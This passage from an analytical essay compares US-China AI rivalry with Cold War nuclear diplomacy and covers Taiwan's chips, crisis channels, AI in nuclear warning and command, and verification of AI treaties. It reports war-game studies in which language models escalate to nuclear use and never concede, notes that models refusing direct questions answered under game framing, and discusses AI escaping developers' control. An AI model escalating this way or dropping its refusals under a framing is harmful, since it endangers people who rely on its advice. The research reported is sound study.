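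By the usual estimate, Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used to train AI models. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Many Taiwanese think this "silicon shield" protects them. The world, including China, would suffer badly if the factories stopped, and the United States has a strong reason to defend them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output.

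The chips could also make an attack more tempting, because China might gain from putting Taiwan's chip factories out of action. Capturing them is probably not the attraction, since they would soon stop working without foreign parts, software and engineers. China might gain more from disabling them because American export controls already deny it most of their best products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for 2026 provide about 26 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. If war stopped production in Taiwan and factories elsewhere could replace a tenth of Nvidia's supply, the American advantage in new chips would shrink to about 2.6 to 1.

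The comparison makes China's position look better than it would be, since the United States would keep the chips it already has and a war would disrupt Chinese factories too. But it shows how export controls weaken the silicon shield. A leader in Beijing who cared mainly about prosperity would see a war as a disaster, while one who expected AGI within a few years might see it as a chance to stop the United States from pulling ahead.

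Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, so chips are more likely to affect when it might attack than whether it wants to. Moving chip production to Arizona would leave the United States less exposed in a war, but it would also give Washington one less reason to fight for the island.

### Berlin on land, Taiwan at sea

About 10,000 American, British and French soldiers were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city for long, but the Soviet Union would have had to kill some of them to take it. The United States has no such garrison in Taiwan, ended its defence treaty with the island in 1980, and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight.

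A blockade of Taiwan would also differ from the Berlin blockade of 1948. The Western powers flew supplies over the Soviet roadblocks, so Stalin would have had to shoot first to stop them. Taiwan has 23 million people and imports nearly all its energy, far more than aircraft could deliver. The United States would have to send ships through a Chinese blockade and hope that nobody fired, or break it by force. China might not need ships to close the ports. *Blockade by Fire* (International Security, 2026) examines whether it could do so with missiles.

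In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a visible border at a Berlin checkpoint and stood still for most of a day while the leaders arranged a withdrawal. Ships and aircraft cannot stand still in the same way, and the Taiwan Strait has no agreed line for them to stay behind.

A confrontation at sea has some advantages over one on land. An invasion fleet would take weeks to gather, and satellites would detect it, giving diplomats time they would not have had if Soviet tanks had driven into West Berlin. A clash between warships could also end without killing civilians, although by the logic of the stability-instability paradox, this might make leaders more willing to risk one.

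### Close encounters

In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Such intercepts became less common after Biden and Xi met that November. Taiwan is under steadier pressure. Its defence ministry counted more than 3,000 flights by Chinese military aircraft into its air defence zone in 2024.

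In April 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone for hours.

The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, and their naval and air officers hold regular safety talks under a 1998 agreement. The commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan spoke directly for the first time in September 2024. In November 2025 the defence ministers agreed to set up more military channels. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI.

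China tends to close these channels when they matter most. It suspended several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Six months later its defence minister refused an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials argue that reliable crisis talks would encourage American forces to operate close to China's coast, so Beijing finds some uncertainty useful. Moscow took a different view after the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened its leaders.

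### What AI could do to a crisis

AI could shorten the time available for decisions even if it controlled no weapons. A commander whose rival can plan a response in minutes will feel pressure to let software plan his own. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that today's systems could speed up escalation, reinforce blind spots in leaders' thinking and overwhelm them with information. SIPRI (2025) also sees a higher risk of unintended nuclear escalation, although it expects AI to improve warning and targeting.

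Leaders may also trust a machine too much, or trust the wrong one. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI may miss things people grasp intuitively and that opponents can manipulate it. They cite Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who argues that a system programmed to treat every government as a rational actor might have made mistakes in 1962 that the people in charge avoided. Such a system would probably have attributed the attack on Anderson's plane to a decision by Khrushchev.

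A country can show its rival a missile, but if it reveals that it has hacked into the rival's command network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. The country therefore has to keep the intrusion secret, and the rival may enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is. Rendall and colleagues think two countries could go to war this way, each expecting to win. Discovering an intrusion can be dangerous too, because the access needed for spying may also let an intruder shut the network down, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder intended.

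Forged evidence could come from either government or from someone who wanted them to fight. Experts might expose a convincing fake video of a sinking ship within an hour, but that could be too late to prevent a military response. Fakes also make true evidence less persuasive. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the United Nations displayed photographs of the missile sites in Cuba, which convinced much of the world. Today many people would assume that similar photographs were made by AI.

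AI could also make crises safer. It could check one sensor against another, spot a forgery, translate a message at once or suggest explanations that a leader's advisers had missed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might be less affected than people by emotion and cognitive limits. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide, if they used the minutes it saved to think.

Better warning is probably the most valuable of these benefits, but it has a catch. An officer who sees an alarm has to weigh two chances, that an attack has really begun and that the system is wrong. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly:

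chance of an attack ÷ (chance of an attack + chance of a false alarm)

These invented daily figures show how the answer changes:

| Situation | Chance of an attack | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, ordinary system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Crisis, ordinary system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, system improved by AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

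The improved system gives a hundredth as many false alarms, but officers would have good reason to believe those that remained. If its makers had overestimated its accuracy and it was no better than the ordinary system, officers would be almost certain of an attack when the true odds were even. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes an article in which Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns of this kind of error, saying that combining many sources with AI "may create false confidence". Petrov's distrust of his equipment was useful, and such distrust will become rarer as the equipment improves.

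### AI in nuclear command

American early warning is already partly automatic. Machines detect and track possible launches, and officers then judge what the detections mean. The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how the system processes, checks and presents warning data. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was also looking for AI to make sense of confusing missile-defence data.

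Experts disagree about how far nuclear-armed states have integrated AI into their nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The exception they mention is cybersecurity for the command system. The Arms Control Association says that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into their nuclear operations rapidly. Its claim covers all of these states, not just the United States, but it gives few examples and makes the claim in a newsletter that also asks for donations. Scharre and Depp's account is more specific, though outsiders can see much less of what Russia and China are doing than of what the United States is doing.

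Most nuclear powers have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. But a president making that decision could still rely on an AI-written summary. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that governments have not agreed on any limits on AI tools in the rest of their nuclear operations.

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a launch, though its system used no AI. Perimeter, or the "dead hand", went into service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered leaving out the officers, but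 the final system kept them.

Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who knew that someone would retaliate even if they died had less reason to launch at the first warning. It would have deterred an attack better if Moscow had disclosed it. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker country that was losing ground might go further and hand the launch decision to a machine. A War on the Rocks article describes Russia as a possible candidate.

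### Language models as leaders

Armed forces already use AI for planning and analysis, though nobody seriously proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war. Researchers have therefore tested how models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which five models each played eight countries at once over fourteen simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

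In 2026 Payne ran a more elaborate test, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the game replaced its choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

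At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In simulated crises, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never won and used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time, but when there was a deadline it used them in every game and won 75 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, whereas Khrushchev and Kennedy both made concessions in the 1962 Cuban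 missile crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country in the leading role and asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

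The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted games, and an average game gave the two players about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

A model that almost always holds back can therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The gap between 47 and 95 percent must have other causes, and the design of Payne's game is an obvious candidate. Players could win the game, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again.

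*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found some support for this. Two AI players in a border dispute set their own goals and repeatedly found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the organisers told that player to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves instead of a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

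Small changes in wording can also change how models behave in a crisis. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation about Greenland, all eight models became more aggressive when the instructions primed them to think about coercion. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models played a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and some launched far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several of the models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but answered when it was presented as a move in a game.

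This sensitivity can also make models safer. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Making its answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation first cut it by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they tested only one model, and an officer in a hurry could just as easily write a prompt that makes escalation more likely.

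Unpredictable answers are harder to fix. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others, an inconsistency that an adviser who asked only once would not see.

It is also unclear whether people would do better, because most of these experiments had no human players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan. The models made the same choices as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the models and the students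 chose harsher actions as the simulations went on. However, students may not act as national leaders would. Real crises between nuclear powers aren't a fair comparison either, because all of them so far have ended without nuclear use.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use such games to guide military plans or crisis responses without safety evidence that others can check. He lists "decision laundering" among the dangers. He would use the games only to find out how the models fail, before an officer has to decide whether to trust one.

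## Agreements between rivals

The first treaty to seriously restrict American and Soviet nuclear tests came eighteen years after Hiroshima. The United States and China have discussed AI officially only since 2024. So far they have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to go on talking and to open a channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union began with similar steps, and agreed on limits only when both wanted them and each could check what the other was doing.

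### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then discuss controls. Within three weeks of Baruch's proposal, the US Navy tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll.

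The order mattered because each version left one side exposed. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also reviews, blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics as well for the plan's failure. But they find it remarkable that anyone considered such a plan at all. The shock of the bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable enough for powerful people to seriously discuss giving up a monopoly.

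Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a country will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. An American offer to freeze AI at today's level would have this problem, because the United States has several times as much compute as China.

### What made agreement possible

| Agreement | What made it possible | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | The Cuban crisis | No check needed |
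| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The Cuban crisis and public fear of fallout | Aircraft and satellites could detect tests above ground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China's bomb, and fear that West Germany and others would be next | International inspectors visited nuclear sites in countries without bombs |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rough parity in missiles | Satellites photographed launchers and radars |
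| INF Treaty, 1987 | The tension of the early 1980s, and Gorbachev | Inspectors visited bases and watched factory gates |

The hotline was the easiest agreement to reach because neither side could gain much by misusing it. The link, a teleprinter rather than a telephone, was working ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American warplanes were flying only to help a damaged American ship.

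Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, who suspected them of wanting to spy, offered no more than three. The two sides settled the argument by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and both exploded more bombs after 1963 than before. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, which was what the public feared.

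The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The other signatories agreed not to build any in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the number of nuclear powers.

SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Satellites made this possible because they could see new launchers being built, which took many months for a silo and years in an open shipyard for a submarine. In the treaty, each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

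But a camera could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based missiles and put three warheads on each of 550 of them:

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads

The treaty limited launchers, which satellites could count, so the two countries competed by adding warheads that satellites could not see inside the missiles. The United States doubled the number of warheads in its land-based forces without adding launchers, and the Soviet Union soon did the same.

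The INF Treaty avoided much of this trouble by banning every land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors did not need an exact count, since any such missile they found after the deadline was a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a larger, permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one. American inspectors therefore lived nearby and X-rayed containers leaving the factory, which earlier Soviet leaders would have called espionage.

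### Who cheated

In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland could help guide missile defences. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union then tore it down.

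A much worse case was the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which both superpowers signed and which provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials could not prove otherwise. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

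The Soviet Union mostly respected the limits on missile launchers during the same years that it violated the ban on biological weapons, probably because satellites could detect new missile silos but not what scientists were growing in a laboratory.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its written account of the meeting. Nobody can verify the promise, but like the hotline, it commits them to little that either would want to refuse, since neither government has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war.

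Talks then lapsed when Trump returned to office. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart them, and officials planned the first AI dialogue of his presidency for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, says the visit made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, some of them American, were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

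Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the most concrete results. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But the White House did not define an incident. If an American company lost control of a model for an hour, officials would have to decide whether to tell Beijing, even though the event would be embarrassing and might have done no harm.

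The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

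Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control.

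| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed, in almost the same words |
| Military decisions | People must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Global rules | The White House science adviser rejects any "drift toward global governance" | The foreign minister wants "globally applicable rules and standards" |

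Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing its own target. He later spoke of launching a "major military operation". Both armed forces are developing weapons that could violate the first version, while the second would change almost nothing, since no government is known to be planning to let software start a war. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that mentioned it.

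The United States and China have parallel written statements on nuclear weapons, the dialogue and the incident channel, but no treaty and no written limit on anything either country builds. Their leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What inspectors could see

If the two governments wanted a limit on AI, compute would be the obvious thing to count. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to treat a model as a frontier model. In a long training run, an H100 chip typically manages around 40 percent of its top speed:

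0.4 × 989 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^14 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip

Large training runs are hard to conceal, at least for now. A developer who wanted to finish one in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a small city. With 1,000 chips hidden in a warehouse, the same run would take eight years.

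Satellites would be less useful for checking compliance than they were with missiles. Cottier and Bye's highest plausible estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times their lowest. An estimate that imprecise could reveal a huge secret data centre, but not whether a known one was 20 percent over its limit. Nor could it show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

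That would require inspectors to have evidence from inside the building. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to get it. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually combine these methods to check compliance with confidence, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attempts to fool it.

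Yonadav Shavit outlined one such method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, the chips occasionally record a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer keeps the full record of the run. Inspectors later pick some stretches of training at random, repeat them and see whether the fingerprints match. If a developer had lied about 5 percent of the stretches and inspectors repeated 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one lie would be:

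1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The inspectors would not need to repeat the whole run, but they could only test chips they knew about. So a treaty would have to start with a reliable count of the chips in each country, which smuggling already makes difficult.

### What they could not see

Epoch AI estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, the same result would take 1/27 of the compute after three years, so the warehouse of 1,000 chips could produce it in less than four months instead of eight years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the treaty's limit, which would eventually cover ordinary companies and universities. They would also have to guess how far to lower it, because a method can fit in a short document or in one engineer's head, and neither side would know what the other had found. Hidden warheads posed a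 similar problem, although they still needed missiles to deliver them.

Checking how someone uses a finished model is harder still. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same system can serve a bank and an air force, often with no visible difference, and both uses are spread throughout the economy. To confirm that a model had no military role, an inspector would have to see many military and commercial secrets. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk worked because it let inspectors answer a narrow question about a rocket without learning much else.

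Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to have separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help cover compliance costs and shut out firms that refused.

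The proposal deals sensibly with the business side, but an army at war benefits from hiding what its systems are. Anyone can put an open-weight model into a drone without asking the model's developer. The proposed cartel might work better for a few expensive systems, such as those connected to nuclear command, than for cheap weapons like those both sides use in Ukraine.

### A danger to the winner

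A superintelligent system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as much as the rival, whereas an atomic bomb in an American bunker was mainly a danger to other countries. Racing makes such a loss of control more likely. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to care whether the other's AI is safe, even if it expects to win. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power, and expects the need for some coordination to be in constant tension with the rivalry.

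The closest nuclear parallel is probably fallout, which also fell on the country that set off the bomb. In the late 1950s, scientists in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Parents understood the finding at once, which helped build support for the test ban. Nobody has a comparable measurement for loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and the first unmistakable evidence might come too late to be useful.

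*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In 1946 the United States, which had the bomb, proposed international control, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have it, objected. Now China is behind in AI and asks for global rules, while the United States suspects a trap. Xi may be sincere, but rules that slowed the most advanced AI development would also help China catch up.

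Governments that fear the same danger may still hesitate to share technology that reduces it. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. More complicated safety technologies required more technical cooperation and trust, because explaining them could reveal other secrets. Sharing a method for keeping an AI model obedient could likewise show a rival how the model was trained, and could also make the rival's models more useful.

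### Limits without the superpowers

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

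OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. If it always assigns the right word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has fallen steadily as models have improved.

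Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thinks the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could make a model less confident in its predictions without making it worse at writing software. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. SALT I similarly pushed both sides to add warheads, because it limited only launchers. Kaplan's objection is good, but it applies more to the measure than to the idea of agreeing on limits.

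An agreement between companies would have other weaknesses. American competition law may forbid rivals from jointly slowing AI development, and Chinese developers would have to join before the US government could rely on the agreement. No company can promise how its country's military will use a model.

Smaller countries have also sought agreements on AI safety. On 9 November six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General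 Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China, which has founded its own forum, WAICO, may find such a framework easier to support than the United States will.

Outsiders sometimes helped the superpowers reach agreement. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ten years before the superpowers signed it. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Governments had argued for decades about whether Moscow would allow this. AI companies could similarly let foreign experts test monitoring devices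 in a data centre, long before any treaty required it.

But Aiken could not have made either superpower give up a missile. Today a few smaller countries have more leverage than Ireland did, because frontier AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Their governments could in principle refuse to supply anyone who broke an agreed limit, but all three rely on the United States for their defence, so they are much more likely to enforce a limit that Washington wants than to impose one on Washington.
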